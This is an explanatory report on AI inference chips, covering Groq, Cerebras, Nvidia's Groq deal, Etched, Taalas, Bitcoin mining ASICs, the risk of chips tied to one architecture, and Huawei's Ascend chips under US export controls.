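Once a chip can read the weights this quickly, other delays matter more. In an August 2026 test, a Groq system running a model with 31 billion weights wrote 3,400 tokens a second, or one every 290 microseconds. If the weights took one byte each and were spread over a full rack, reading them took less than one microsecond. Most of the remaining time was presumably spent on attention over a long prompt and on passing results between chips, because each layer needs the previous layer's output.

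Groq shortens these waits by scheduling the work in advance. On a GPU, the time a step takes can vary, because circuits decide during the run which threads to execute next, and the data the step needs may not be in a nearby cache. Groq's compiler instead fixes the clock cycle in which each chip carries out each instruction and sends each result. This works well with SRAM because reading it always takes the same time.

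Suppose one chip finishes a sum in cycle 1,000 and the link to the next chip takes 200 cycles. The compiler schedules the second chip to use the sum in cycle 1,200. Neither chip has to signal that the data is ready, and no other message can delay it, because the compiler has scheduled those too. Each Groq 3 chip has 96 links to other chips, so a whole rack can follow one schedule.

The method suits work whose steps are the same every time. It is less convenient for mixture-of-experts models, which choose experts based on the token. The schedule has to allow for different choices, so some of the time it reserves will go unused.

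### Cerebras's whole wafer

A chip factory normally makes dozens of processors on each wafer and cuts them apart. Engineers then reconnect them with cables and circuit boards, which carry data more slowly and use more energy than wires on the silicon. Cerebras leaves the processors joined. Its WSE-3 chip is a square about 21.5 centimetres across with 900,000 small cores. Each core has about 49 KB of SRAM and passes results to its neighbours. Together the cores can read 21 petabytes a second from memory, the same as 140 Groq chips combined.

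Every wafer has some defects. Other manufacturers throw away the faulty chips, but Cerebras would have to throw away the whole processor. Cerebras therefore builds spare cores and extra connections into the processor and routes data around the parts that don't work.

A model that needs several wafers can be split by layer, with the early layers on one wafer and the later layers on the next. Little data has to travel between wafers. In Llama 3 70B, for example, each layer passes on 8,192 numbers per token, which take up 16 KB at 16 bits each.

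The wafer also avoids several shortages. Cerebras (2026) told investors in August that it doesn't use HBM or TSMC's advanced packaging or 3-nanometre production. It can therefore grow without competing with Nvidia for packaging. Cerebras's chief executive, Andrew Feldman, said in November that the long wait for GPUs was helping it sell hardware (Wheatley, 2026, *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*).

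### How fast they are

The testing firm Artificial Analysis has measured both systems, though not on the same model:

| System | Model | Tokens a second per user | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq 3 with 100,000-token prompts | Gemma 4 31B | 3,400 | Artificial Analysis |
| Cerebras | Kimi K2.6, 1 trillion weights | Almost 1,000 | Artificial Analysis |
| Cerebras | OpenAI's Codex-Spark | More than 1,000 | Cerebras |
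| Cerebras | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 750 | Cerebras |

For comparison, Nvidia's GB300 rack reached at most 169 tokens a second per user in OpenAI's tests of its own chip, again on different models.

Nvidia says the Groq result was four times as fast as the nearest alternative. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* notes that this figure came from a private system before release, while the others came from live services with paying customers. The private system may have been handling only the tester's requests. Gemma 4 31B also fits in one Groq rack even at 16 bits per weight, so the test doesn't show how the system performs when a model has to be spread across four or more racks.

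The Cerebras speeds are lower but more relevant to frontier AI. GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's leading model when Cerebras began running it in the summer, and Kimi K2.6 has 32 times as many weights as Gemma.

### What the speed costs

The evidence on total output per dollar is mostly indirect, but nearly all of it favours GPUs for users who can wait. A Groq rack can do slightly less arithmetic per second than a GB300 rack, which reaches about 360 petaFLOP/s at 8 bits, and a large model needs several Groq racks. If there are enough requests to keep both kinds of rack busy, the Groq system could produce more per dollar only if each of its racks were much cheaper. Huang himself told Stratechery that adding Groq chips to a GPU system "reduces the throughput".

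Cerebras expects to get up to five times as much output from each wafer if another company's chips do the prefill. If that is right, a wafer that handles whole requests uses up to four-fifths of its capacity on work that a chip with cheaper memory could do. A joint system with AMD was due to enter production by the end of 2026. In a second partnership, Amazon's Trainium3 chips will do the prefill for a service due in early 2027.

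Lower output doesn't matter if customers pay enough for speed. An operator earns the price per token times the number of tokens, so a fast service pays off when

price of fast tokens/price of slow tokens > slow output/fast output

where both outputs come from the same spending on hardware and power. The sixfold price that Dwarkesh Patel mentioned for some coding services would allow output to fall to a sixth.

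Nvidia expects much larger price differences. In its projections, operators charge $0, $3, $6, $45 or $150 per million tokens, depending on the class of service. It also projects that adding Groq chips to Rubin brings in up to ten times as much revenue per watt. However, most of these classes differ in more than speed. The $6 and $45 classes run the same model, with 2 trillion weights, but the $6 class handles up to 128,000 tokens of stored text and the $45 class handles 400,000. Only the $45 and $150 classes match in both model and amount of text, so speed alone seems to account for the 3.3-fold difference between their prices.

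Nvidia also projects up to 35 times the output per megawatt for trillion-weight models. Like the 50-fold figure for Blackwell, that ratio depends heavily on the response speed chosen.

### Nvidia's agreement with Groq

Groq described the deal as a non-exclusive licence to its inference technology. Its founder Jonathan Ross, its president Sunny Madra and other staff would join Nvidia, while Groq would continue as an independent company with its own cloud service. The announcement came on 24 December 2025, according to US senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026), who later wrote to Huang about the deal.

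The senators and most press reports put the price at $20 billion. Nvidia's annual report gives a lower figure of $17 billion, with $13 billion paid at closing and $4 billion due within a year, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). The $3 billion difference may be pay for the engineers who moved, which accountants can treat separately from the purchase price. The $17 billion is only about two weeks of Nvidia's current revenue.

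Nvidia valued the technology at $2.5 billion and recorded $14.4 billion as goodwill, the part of a price that accountants can't assign to particular assets. Goodwill includes the value of a skilled team and of anything else the buyer hopes to gain, such as less competition.

Warren and Blumenthal argue that Nvidia bought Groq "in all but name" and chose a licence to avoid review by competition authorities. Other companies can still license the technology, but they would get it without the people who know how to improve it. The senators also cite a Reuters report that the deal ended talks between OpenAI and Groq about Groq's chips. OpenAI later agreed to use 3 gigawatts of Nvidia capacity for inference.

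Huang says the two companies had begun working together perhaps six months before the deal. Nvidia announced its Groq rack, called LPX, on 16 March 2026 and said in August that it was in full production. The eight months between the deal and August are far too short to design a chip and bring it to production, so Groq must have done most of the design already. The cloud company Nebius is the first outside adopter. Groq, which used to sell chips in competition with Nvidia, expects to be one of the next adopters.

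### Splitting every layer between two chips

Nvidia splits decode between its GPUs and the Groq rack. Each layer of a transformer has an attention step, which reads the KV cache, and a feed-forward step, which in a mixture-of-experts model runs the chosen experts. The GPUs keep the cache in HBM and do the prefill and the attention, while the Groq chips do the feed-forward step with weights held in SRAM.

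The data therefore crosses from GPU to Groq chip and back in every layer. In a model with 60 layers, each token requires 120 crossings. At 1,000 tokens a second, each crossing and the calculation that follows it can together take only about 8 microseconds on average. Cerebras and Amazon's arrangement is simpler. Trainium passes each request to the wafers once, after the prefill, but the wafers then need room for the cache.

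This division of work explains Huang's claim that Groq "couldn't deliver the results" without Rubin. He is probably right for large models and long texts, because SRAM is poorly suited to holding tens of gigabytes of cache per user. A Groq system can run a small model with short prompts on its own, as Groq's cloud service had shown for years.

### Cerebras's contracts and finances

Cerebras has agreed to supply OpenAI with 750 megawatts of inference capacity over several years for more than $20 billion (Cerebras, 2026). OpenAI also lent it $1 billion in January. At the end of September, Cerebras had $26 billion of unfulfilled orders, and Feldman said a significant portion came from OpenAI. If nearly all of the original contract is outstanding, OpenAI's share is more than three-quarters.

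Cerebras has since added Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft as customers. But its total orders rose by only about $600 million in the third quarter, and Wheatley notes concerns that the newer deals are small. Microsoft signed in October, and Cerebras expects revenue from that deal to start in early 2027.

Cerebras also gives major customers warrants, which are rights to buy its shares at a set price. They work like a discount paid in shares. At the end of June, Cerebras still had $1.1 billion in warrant value to deduct from future revenue, equal to about 4% of its orders at the time.

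| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| January–March | $193.4 million | 45% |
| April–June | $180.1 million | 14% |
| July–September | $210.8 million | 20% |

The third-quarter revenue comes from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026) and the margin from Yicai's *Cerebras Systems第三财季核心营收为2.309亿美元 高于预估* (2026). Cerebras prefers an adjusted revenue figure of $230.9 million, which leaves out the warrants and some costs it passes on to customers.

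Nvidia's data-centre revenue is about 500 times as large as Cerebras's, with a gross margin of 75%. Comparing their margins is a little unfair because Cerebras now earns two-thirds of its revenue from its own cloud, where it has to pay for data centres before they fill up. Still, a company with a large lead in speed could normally charge enough to earn a better margin, and so far Cerebras hasn't done so.

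At its third-quarter pace, Cerebras would need about 31 years to fill its orders. It plans to more than triple its revenue in 2027, which would shorten that to nine years. By August it had a little over 600 megawatts of data-centre capacity running or due by the end of 2027, less than it has promised to OpenAI alone. It raised $6.4 billion in its initial public offering, so it has money to build more.

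### Why Huang changed his mind about speed

Huang told Patel that until recently a system with more total output was always better, because tokens were free or nearly free. Now some customers earn so much from AI that they will pay extra for quick answers. His example is Nvidia's software engineers, who each cost several hundred thousand dollars a year and use coding agents all day.

Suppose an engineer costs $150 an hour and waits for an agent to write 100,000 tokens. This takes 17 minutes at 100 tokens a second and less than two at 1,000, so the faster speed saves about $37 of the engineer's time. If fast tokens cost $45 per million instead of $6, the extra charge is $3.90. The fast service is a bargain if the engineer is waiting, but it is worth little if the engineer does something else in the meantime or the agent works overnight.

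Huang told Stratechery that he would add Groq chips for businesses like Anthropic's or OpenAI's, whose coding customers already pay well. He doesn't recommend them for a company with mostly free users, because they would add expense and use up power that could serve more of those users.

He told Patel that Nvidia may add other accelerators if the market changes again, but not just because algorithms change. He still rejects Cerebras's approach, saying that Nvidia simulated a wafer-sized processor, among other alternatives, and found it worse.

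### Did the general platform absorb Groq or concede to it?

Commercially, Nvidia's general platform has absorbed Groq, a specialist, and Nvidia has done something similar before. It added matrix units to its GPUs when specialised chips threatened them, and Huang compares Groq to Mellanox, the networking company whose technology now lets Nvidia's switches do arithmetic. Nvidia is integrating Groq's technology into CUDA, and customers can install the new racks beside their GPUs, so they keep buying from Nvidia. OpenAI has one fewer independent supplier to use as leverage against Nvidia.

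The comparison with matrix units is only partly right. A Tensor Core sits inside the GPU and uses the same memory, so customers still bought one chip for everything. The Groq chip has different memory and runs programs differently, and it can't hold a large model's cache. Stratechery's interviewer reminded Huang that a year before the 2026 launch, Nvidia had shown customers a chart in which its GPUs covered the whole range from high output to high speed. Huang replied that GPUs still cover that range better than any other single system, and that Groq extends the fast end. Nvidia has since written that "Inference is no longer monolithic".

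This is a limited concession about the GPU. Nvidia no longer maintains that one chip is best for all inference, but it still describes the GPU rack as the "flexible, general-purpose" part of the system, and the GPUs do the prefill and attention even when Groq chips are present. The platform of software, racks and network that ties different chips together remains general, and Nvidia now offers to connect other companies' custom chips to that network as well.

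Sales of Groq racks would show how large the concession is. If they stay at a few per cent of Nvidia's revenue, the GPU still suits nearly all inference, and the fast service is a profitable sideline. If they reach a quarter or more, companies that buy only GPUs will be at a real disadvantage. Jon Peddie Research thinks mixed systems may become standard but says their costs and utilisation are still untested in real use.

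Whether buying Groq gives Nvidia control of fast inference depends on its rivals. Cerebras can pair its wafers with AMD's GPUs or Amazon's Trainium, without using any Nvidia chips. A fair test would run the same large model on Rubin alone, Rubin with Groq, and Trainium with Cerebras, at 100, 500 and 1,000 tokens a second per user, and compare the cost per token. If Trainium with Cerebras were cheaper at the higher speeds, Nvidia would not control fast inference even though it bought Groq.

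## Chips tied to one algorithm: Bitcoin miners and single-model AI chips

Groq's and Cerebras's chips can run many different models, but a Bitcoin mining chip can calculate only one function. Such chips arrived in 2013 and replaced GPUs in Bitcoin mining within about a year. Two start-ups, Etched and Taalas, set out to build similarly specialised chips for AI. Etched had given up much of that specialisation by the time it delivered a chip, while Taalas has kept to its plan and now belongs to AMD.

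### Why GPUs lost Bitcoin

Bitcoin miners compete to add the next batch of transactions to a shared record. A miner takes an 80-byte summary of the batch, which includes a number the miner can choose, and runs it twice through a function called SHA-256. The output looks random. If it falls below a threshold, the miner earns new bitcoins. Otherwise, the miner tries another number. Nobody knows a shortcut, so a miner's profit depends on how many attempts the hardware makes and how much electricity each one takes.

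This work is ideal for a fixed circuit. SHA-256 consists of 64 rounds of additions and rearrangements of bits. It needs almost no memory, and Bitcoin has used it unchanged since 2009. Each attempt takes two passes of SHA-256, and a designer can lay out all 128 rounds one after another, so that the chip starts one attempt and finishes another on every clock cycle. A GPU has to fetch instructions for thousands of small steps, and this overhead uses far more energy than the arithmetic.

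| Chip | Year | Joules per trillion attempts |
|---|---|---|
| AMD Radeon HD 5870 (GPU) | 2009 | About 500,000 |
| Avalon, an early ASIC miner | 2013 | About 9,400 |
| Bitmain Antminer S9 | 2016 | About 100 |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 (GPU) | 2022 | Roughly 40,000 |
| Bitmain Antminer S21 XP | 2024 | 13.5 |

The Avalon was about 50 times as efficient as the Radeon, although it was made with much older technology. By 2024 the best miner was about 3,000 times as efficient as a recent GPU. No AI chip has an advantage close to this over GPUs, because Nvidia could add an instruction that does a large piece of a neural network's work at once.

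Bitcoin also pays out a fixed number of coins, which miners share roughly in proportion to their attempts. During 2013 total attempts per second rose several hundredfold, so a GPU that earned one coin a week in January would have earned less than a hundredth of a coin a week by December.

The market for miners then became very concentrated. In its 2018 prospectus, the Chinese company Bitmain put its share of 2017 sales at about three-quarters. A 2025 survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance put Bitmain's share at 82% and the combined share of the three largest makers at more than 99%. Buyers compare miners almost entirely on price and electricity use. They have no software built on a platform like CUDA that they would need to rewrite, so nothing keeps them with a maker whose chip is slightly worse.

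### Ethereum's memory and Monero's changes

Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, used a function that its designers had chosen to discourage such chips. Each attempt read 64 blocks of 128 bytes from unpredictable places in a large table, which grew from about 1 GB in 2015 to about 5 GB in 2022. The speed limit was therefore

attempts per second = memory bandwidth/8,192 bytes

Nvidia's RTX 3070, a gaming GPU, had a memory bandwidth of 448 GB a second, which limited it to 55 million attempts a second at its normal settings. Owners who sped up the memory got about 60 million. A specialised chip could do the arithmetic more efficiently, but it needed as much memory bandwidth to make the same number of attempts. Bitmain's E9 miner of 2022 used about 0.8 joules per million attempts, compared with about 2 for a well-tuned RTX 3070. This 2.5-fold advantage was useful, but small enough that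 GPUs could still compete.

Ethereum ended mining in September 2022. GPU owners could sell their cards to gamers or rent them out for other work, while owners of specialised miners could only switch to mining much smaller currencies.

In April 2018, the developers of another currency, Monero, changed its mining function to disable specialised mining machines that had just appeared. Bitcoin's users could in principle do the same, but the owners of its mining machines would have good reason to resist because they would lose their investment. Bitcoin's algorithm is stable partly because so much hardware depends on it.

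AI decode resembles Ethereum mining more than Bitcoin mining, because memory bandwidth limits its speed. But the table used in Ethereum mining changed every few days, while a finished model's weights never need to change, so a designer can build them into the chip.

### Etched: from transformers only to many architectures

The investment firm Kleiner Perkins describes Etched's original idea as a bet that transformers would become AI's dominant architecture. Etched's planned chip, Sohu, would run only transformers. In a job advertisement, Etched promised ten times the output of Nvidia's B200. In the same advertisement, it argued that training runs were becoming so large that companies would settle on fewer architectures, which would create a market for chips tied to a single one.

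Etched has since moved to accelerators that support a variety of architectures, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation*. A press release carried in VCAonline's *Etched Raises $700M at a $21B Valuation* says Etched's systems already run "non-transformer designs". Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Etched* names Mamba, a state-space model, among the designs they can handle. Sequoia is an investor, so its account shows what Etched's backers think customers want but doesn't independently confirm what the systems can run.

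The advantages that Etched now advertises don't depend on transformers. Etched's *Frontier Inference Clusters* (2026) describes arithmetic circuits that run at less than half the usual voltage. Halving a circuit's voltage cuts the energy it uses per switch by about three quarters, although it also switches more slowly. Many AI chips lower their clock speed under heavy load to avoid overheating. Etched says its chips can run mixture-of-experts models with a trillion weights at more than 80% of peak speed without lowering their clock speed.

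Etched also combines HBM with SRAM and connects its chips with its own links. According to 财联社's *AI芯片初创公司Etched估值达210亿美元 量化交易巨头Jane Street成首个客户* (2026), the company says some exchanges between chips take 700 nanoseconds, compared with about 4,000 on Nvidia's Blackwell. In a model with 60 layers and two exchanges per layer, this would cut exchange time from 0.48 to 0.08 milliseconds per token. A service that writes 1,000 tokens a second has only one millisecond for each, so 0.4 milliseconds would be a large saving.

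By August 2026 Etched had shipped its first rack, to the trading firm Jane Street, and had more than $1 billion in customer contracts. Jane Street said it was pleased with early tests, according to Etched's *From Zero to One* (2026), but the firm also led the $700 million investment round announced the same day. Etched gave no speeds for any named model in its June or August announcements, so outsiders cannot yet compare its rack with Nvidia's. Deutscher reports that Nvidia backed Etched's previous round.

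### Taalas: a chip for each model

Taalas advertises 17,000 tokens a second on Llama 3.1 8B, and anyone could test the speed in its online demonstration. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator delivers up to 17,000 tokens/s* (2026) reports that a reviewer got about 15,000 to 16,000 on ordinary questions. ITdaily's *28 times faster than Nvidia B200* repeats Taalas's own comparison, in which a B200 reaches 594 tokens a second on the same model and Cerebras reaches 1,981.

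Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* explains that the chip, HC1, stores the weights in a form of read-only memory. It has 53 billion transistors for 8 billion weights, which is fewer than seven per weight even counting the transistors that do other jobs. SRAM needs almost that many to store a single bit. Read-only memory can therefore hold far more in the same space and, like SRAM, it sits next to the arithmetic circuits.

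Speed per user doesn't show the Taalas chip's total output. If the chip serves one user at a time, a B200 can match its output by serving 29 users at 594 tokens a second each. But the B200 uses about five times as much power. To match five Taalas chips, which together use about the same power, it would have to serve 143 users at that speed, which would be much harder because each user's KV cache adds to the memory traffic.

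Taalas limits the expense of designing a new chip for each model by changing only two of the chip's more than 100 layers, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). The company says it can turn a model it has never seen into a chip in two months. Bajic says the first product cost $30 million and took a team of 24.

Model size is a harder problem than design cost. HC2, the planned second-generation chip, is meant to hold about 20 billion weights, so a model with a trillion weights would need 50 chips. Each chip would hold different weights and need its own masks for those two layers, for a total of 100 new masks. If the developer retrained the model a month later, Taalas would have to replace all 100. Small add-on adjustments could postpone this, but they can't turn one model into its successor.

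In February, Bajic promised a mid-sized reasoning model on HC1 in the spring and a frontier model on HC2 in the winter. When AMD agreed to buy the company in August, SiliconANGLE still described HC1 as a test chip and HC2 as planned. AMD completed the purchase on 17 November for about $2.9 billion, up to $1.4 billion of which is conditional, according to 박 (2026), in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*.

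AMD intends to use the technology alongside its GPUs, as Nvidia does with Groq's. Three days after the purchase, LeMagIT's *Puces IA : AMD consolide son offre avec les puces de Taalas* (2026) noted that it was still unclear how AMD would do this. One natural use would be speculative decoding, in which a small model built into a Taalas chip would draft text and a large model on a GPU would check it. The small model's mistakes would then slow the output somewhat but wouldn't reach the user.

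### The price of betting on one algorithm

A buyer can put a price on the risk that an algorithm goes out of use. Suppose a chip lasts L years, and the algorithm it needs is dropped at a steady rate of h a year. The chance that the chip is still useful after t years is e^(−ht). Adding this up over the chip's life gives

expected useful life = (1 − e^(−hL))/h

A general chip stays useful for all L years, whichever algorithm people use. To do the same expected work for the money, the specialised chip's performance per dollar has to be higher by a factor of

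hL/(1 − e^(−hL))

For a chip that lasts four years, the results are:

| Rate at which the algorithm is dropped (h) | Chance that it lasts four years | Expected useful life | Performance per dollar needed, relative to a general chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 82% | 3.6 years | 1.1 times |
| 0.1 | 67% | 3.3 years | 1.2 times |
| 0.3 | 30% | 2.3 years | 1.7 times |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.7 years | 2.3 times |
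| 1 | 2% | 1.0 year | 4.1 times |
| 2 | 0.03% | 0.5 years | 8.0 times |

The formula also gives the maximum risk that a given advantage can offset. If Etched's original chip had really produced ten times as much as a B200 for the same price, it would have paid for itself at any h up to 2.5. Its buyers would have been better off than with B200s even if transformers had disappeared after five months on average. The twofold efficiency of the fixed-function unit in Nvidia's Xavier would offset an h of 0.4 if it translated fully into performance per dollar. The 1.12-fold gain that Dally allows for removing instruction overhead would offset only about 0.06.

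The size of the advantage therefore matters at least as much as the risk. The argument over Sohu was mostly about whether transformers would last. That would hardly have mattered if the chip had ten times the performance, but with only 1.12 times, even a small chance of a new architecture would have ruined the case for it.

The factor of 1.7 falls to 1.5 if GPUs improve by 48% a year, as the break-even model assumes, because a chip's later years are then worth less and losing them matters less. But the algorithm can also go out of use after engineers fix the design and before the buyer installs the chip. Etched took three years to deliver its first rack, and at an h of 0.3, there is a 59% chance that the algorithm goes out of use during such a wait. If design accounts for $1,000 of the cost of a $7,000 chip, covering the cost of failed designs raises that amount to about $2,500 and the factor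 from 1.7 to 2.1, before allowing for better GPUs.

Taalas's two months greatly reduce the second problem, but each of its chips depends on a single model, and models change much faster than architectures. OpenAI's leading model was GPT-5.2 at the start of 2026 and GPT-5.6 Sol by the summer. If a customer always wants the newest model, h is about 2 and the chip needs eight times the performance per dollar. For a customer happy to keep using a small model to sort emails, h might be 0.3 or less.

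Taalas can also plan for its chips to have short lives. Bajic says its system costs a twentieth as much to build as the alternatives. Buying a new system every year for four years would then cost a fifth as much as buying GPUs once. This comparison relies on the company's own figure for an 8-billion-weight model, and nobody has shown that it would hold for a large one.

### How much the transformer has changed since 2017

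Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017. A chip with that original design wired into its circuits would have had trouble with several later changes:

| Change | Well-known early example | Effect on a chip wired for the 2017 design |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping the half of the network that reads the input separately | GPT, 2018 | Still works, with some circuits idle |
| Marking each token's position by rotating numbers inside the attention step | Llama, 2023 | Fails, because the 2017 design adds positions only once, at the start |
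| Sharing parts of the KV cache between attention heads | Llama 2, 2023 | Works, but without the saving in memory |
| Mixture of experts | Mixtral, 2023 | Works only by running every expert on every token |
| Storing the KV cache in compressed form | DeepSeek-V2, 2024 | Can't use the compressed data directly |
| Replacing some attention layers with recurrent ones | Jamba, 2024 | Fails, because these layers update a running summary with each token |

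The effect of these changes depends on how much of the model's design is wired into the chip. Four of the six (rotated positions, mixture of experts, the compressed cache and recurrent layers) would have stopped the fully wired chip from running new models properly. Four changes in nine years give an h of about 0.44 a year, so the chip would have needed about 2.1 times a GPU's performance per dollar.

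A chip that fixed only the broad outline, with attention in every layer, and left the details programmable would have had trouble with only one of the six, the recurrent layers. This gives an h of 0.11 and a factor of 1.2. Recurrent layers now appear even in the smallest versions of a mainstream model family. *Qwenputer* (Agrawal, 2026) shows them in a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion weights.

A chip such as a TPU, whose design assumes only that AI models do a lot of matrix multiplication, would have remained useful through every change in those models since AlexNet in 2012.

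These rates are very rough. One event in nine years is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from nearly zero to 0.6 a year, and no events in 14 years is compatible with a rate as high as 0.2. The record also comes mainly from models with published weights, because the leading American labs keep most of their architectures secret.

Counting changes in this way probably overstates the risk for many buyers, because an old model still works after a new design appears. A company can keep serving a 2023 model on a 2023 chip if its customers are satisfied. But a frontier lab has to follow if a competitor's new architecture halves the cost of each token, and a chip that can't run the new design then loses most of its value at once.

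### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) gives a reason architectures might change slowly even if better ones exist. An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available chips and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Her main example is the neural network itself. Researchers had invented backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to adjust a network's weights, by the 1960s, and by 1989 they had combined it with deep networks to recognise images. But it took about three decades for most of the field to accept deep networks. CPUs were poorly suited to multiplying matrices, and much of the specialised AI hardware of the 1980s was better suited to logic-based programs. GPUs were designed for graphics but turned out to be good at multiplying matrices. In 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network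 that could recognise cats, and a year later other researchers did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

The transformer also benefited from GPUs. During training, a transformer lets a GPU process all the tokens of a text at once, whereas the recurrent networks of 2017 had to process them in order. Recurrent layers returned to large models after researchers found ways to rearrange the layers' calculations into matrix multiplications. This fits Hooker's argument, because recurrence returned in a form that suited GPUs.

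Her example of an idea that hardware may have held back is the capsule network, a design for recognising objects from different angles. Its unusual operations run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs, so few researchers could test how well it might work at a large scale.

Chip designers reinforce this pattern because, by an estimate Hooker cites, a chip is worth developing only if its use lasts more than three years. For a chip with a four-year life, an expected use of three years requires an h below about 0.15. Designers therefore choose operations that researchers already use heavily, researchers keep using the operations that run fast, and h stays low. Even Extropic, which makes chips that calculate with random bits, is adapting transformer-like models to its hardware because its customers run such models (*Z1T*, 2026). It expects its chips to lead to new kinds of model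 eventually.

The main objection to Hooker rests on the computer scientist Rich Sutton's argument that the methods that gain most from more computing power win in the end. On this view, which Google DeepMind researchers Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg discuss on the blog Computer Architecture Today, deep learning "won fair and square". A shared type of chip may even make the competition between ideas fairer, since everyone tests them on the same machines and benefits from the same improvements.

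They reply that a dominant design hides the hardware lottery, because nobody notices missing hardware until they need it. They add that doubling the computing power used for training reduces a model's errors by only about 5%, while a single better algorithm can bring as much improvement as decades of faster chips. Sutton's argument also can't fully refute Hooker's, because researchers find out which methods gain from more computing power by running them on the chips they have. A method that would scale well on a different chip may perform poorly on a GPU.

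A better objection is that early neural networks lacked more than hardware. They also needed better training methods and large collections of labelled images, which became available only around 2009. Faster matrix multiplication in 1990 might not have brought the breakthrough forward by 20 years. Hooker accepts that it is hard to know what would have happened with other chips.

Hardware also adapts to ideas that are close to the mainstream. In 2020 Hooker cited the removal of many of a network's weights as an example of a good technique that chips didn't support. The same year, Nvidia released a GPU that could skip some of the zeros this leaves, though only if they followed a regular pattern. Ideas that need a completely different kind of chip probably fare much worse in the hardware lottery.

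If Hooker is even partly right, the past record is a somewhat misleading guide for buyers of specialised chips. A low h is good for the buyer whatever its cause, but stability that comes from shared habit can end suddenly. A lab with programmable chips and AI agents to write the kernels can test unusual architectures far more cheaply than researchers could in 2020. If one turns out much better, many labs will want to switch at about the same time.

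Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg recommend keeping the efficient matrix units and adding more programmable circuits around them. They argue that hardware "has already become too specialized" if it can't run new approaches as they appear. Etched's investors say its rack now passes that test. Taalas's chips fail it because each is built to run a single model, but that will matter less if AMD can replace them as cheaply and quickly as Taalas has promised.

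## Huawei: building an alternative when Nvidia's chips are restricted

The buyers described so far could weigh the cost of leaving Nvidia against what they would save. Chinese AI developers mostly can't, because the US won't let them buy Nvidia's best chips and their own government discourages them from buying the rest. They have to pay for new software even if switching doesn't save them money. Many have turned to Huawei, the telecoms and smartphone company that designs the Ascend line of AI chips.

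### Restrictions from both sides

Huawei launched Ascend in 2018 with the 910, a chip that outperformed the mainstream Nvidia GPUs of the time, according to Caixin Global (2025). In 2020, US sanctions stopped TSMC from making chips for Huawei. In October 2022 the US restricted sales of the fastest AI chips to all of China. Nvidia designed slower versions for Chinese customers, and a year later the US banned those too, as the South China Morning Post reported.

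Nvidia then sold China a still slower GPU, the H20, until Washington blocked it in April 2025. That summer the US government agreed to allow sales in return for 15% of the revenue, but Fortune (2025) reported in late August that Nvidia had not yet shipped any H20s under the new licences. In September Beijing banned certain Nvidia chips, according to Semafor's *China tech companies tout AI chip advancements* (2025). When President Trump later agreed to sales of the much faster H200, Beijing was already steering companies towards domestic chips. Huang says Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls (ChinaTechNews, *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China*, 2026).

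Nvidia has been able to ship small numbers of H200s since February 2026. Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026) reports that these chips brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to July, or under $890 million, and that Nvidia sold fewer than it was permitted to.

### Why the US rules catch specialised chips too

The US rules don't depend on whether a chip is general-purpose. The Commerce Department's rule of October 2023 gives each chip a score:

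score = peak speed in trillions of operations a second × bits per number

A data-centre chip needs a licence for China if it scores 4,800 or more. The limit is lower for chips that pack a lot of speed into a small area, so that sellers can't get around the rule with many small chips.

| Chip | Type | Peak speed at 8 bits, without skipped zeros | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | GPU | 296 | 2,368 |
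| Nvidia H100 and H200 | GPU | 1,979 | 15,832 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | Specialised | About 2,500 | About 20,000 |
| Google Ironwood | Specialised | About 4,600 | About 37,000 |

Nvidia designed the H20 to score just under 2,400, the lower export threshold for a chip of its density. Its limited processing power made it slow at training, but the score doesn't measure memory speed. The H20 reads its memory at 4 terabytes a second, faster than the H100, which made it good at decode. In 2025 Washington blocked the H20 by requiring an export licence for it and any other chip that matched its memory or connection bandwidth.

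In January 2026 the Commerce Department said it would consider applications to export a chip to China case by case if the chip scored below 21,000 and had memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes a second. The H200 is under both limits, and Trainium3 is too, according to Amazon's figures. Google's Ironwood TPU is over both, so a Chinese company can't avoid the controls by ordering a TPU instead of a GPU.

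### How the shortage of memory shaped the Ascend 950

Huawei's current chip, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same processor. Epoch AI puts its peak speed at 1 petaFLOP/s at 8 bits, about half that of Nvidia's H100 from 2022. The 950PR, meant for prefill, reads its memory at only 1.6 terabytes a second, while the 950DT, meant for decode, reaches 4 terabytes a second.

US controls on high-bandwidth memory seem to explain the split. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, was producing very little of it at the start of 2026 but had plenty of a slower, cheaper type. Huawei could use the slower type for prefill, where bandwidth matters less, and save the high-bandwidth memory for decode.

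Manufacturing limits shaped the processor too. Huawei depends on the Chinese factory company SMIC, whose best process fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. SMIC's chips probably also have more defects. If defects are spread evenly over a wafer, then

share of working chips = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone processors work. At that defect rate, only 18% of pieces of silicon the size of those in the previous Ascend, the 910C (665 mm²), would work, compared with 35% of pieces the size of those in the 950 (about 400 mm²). The smaller pieces give Huawei twice as much usable silicon per wafer but make each chip slower. The 910C counts as 0.79 of an H100 and the newer 950 as 0.5, though the 950, unlike the 910C, can calculate with 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point numbers.

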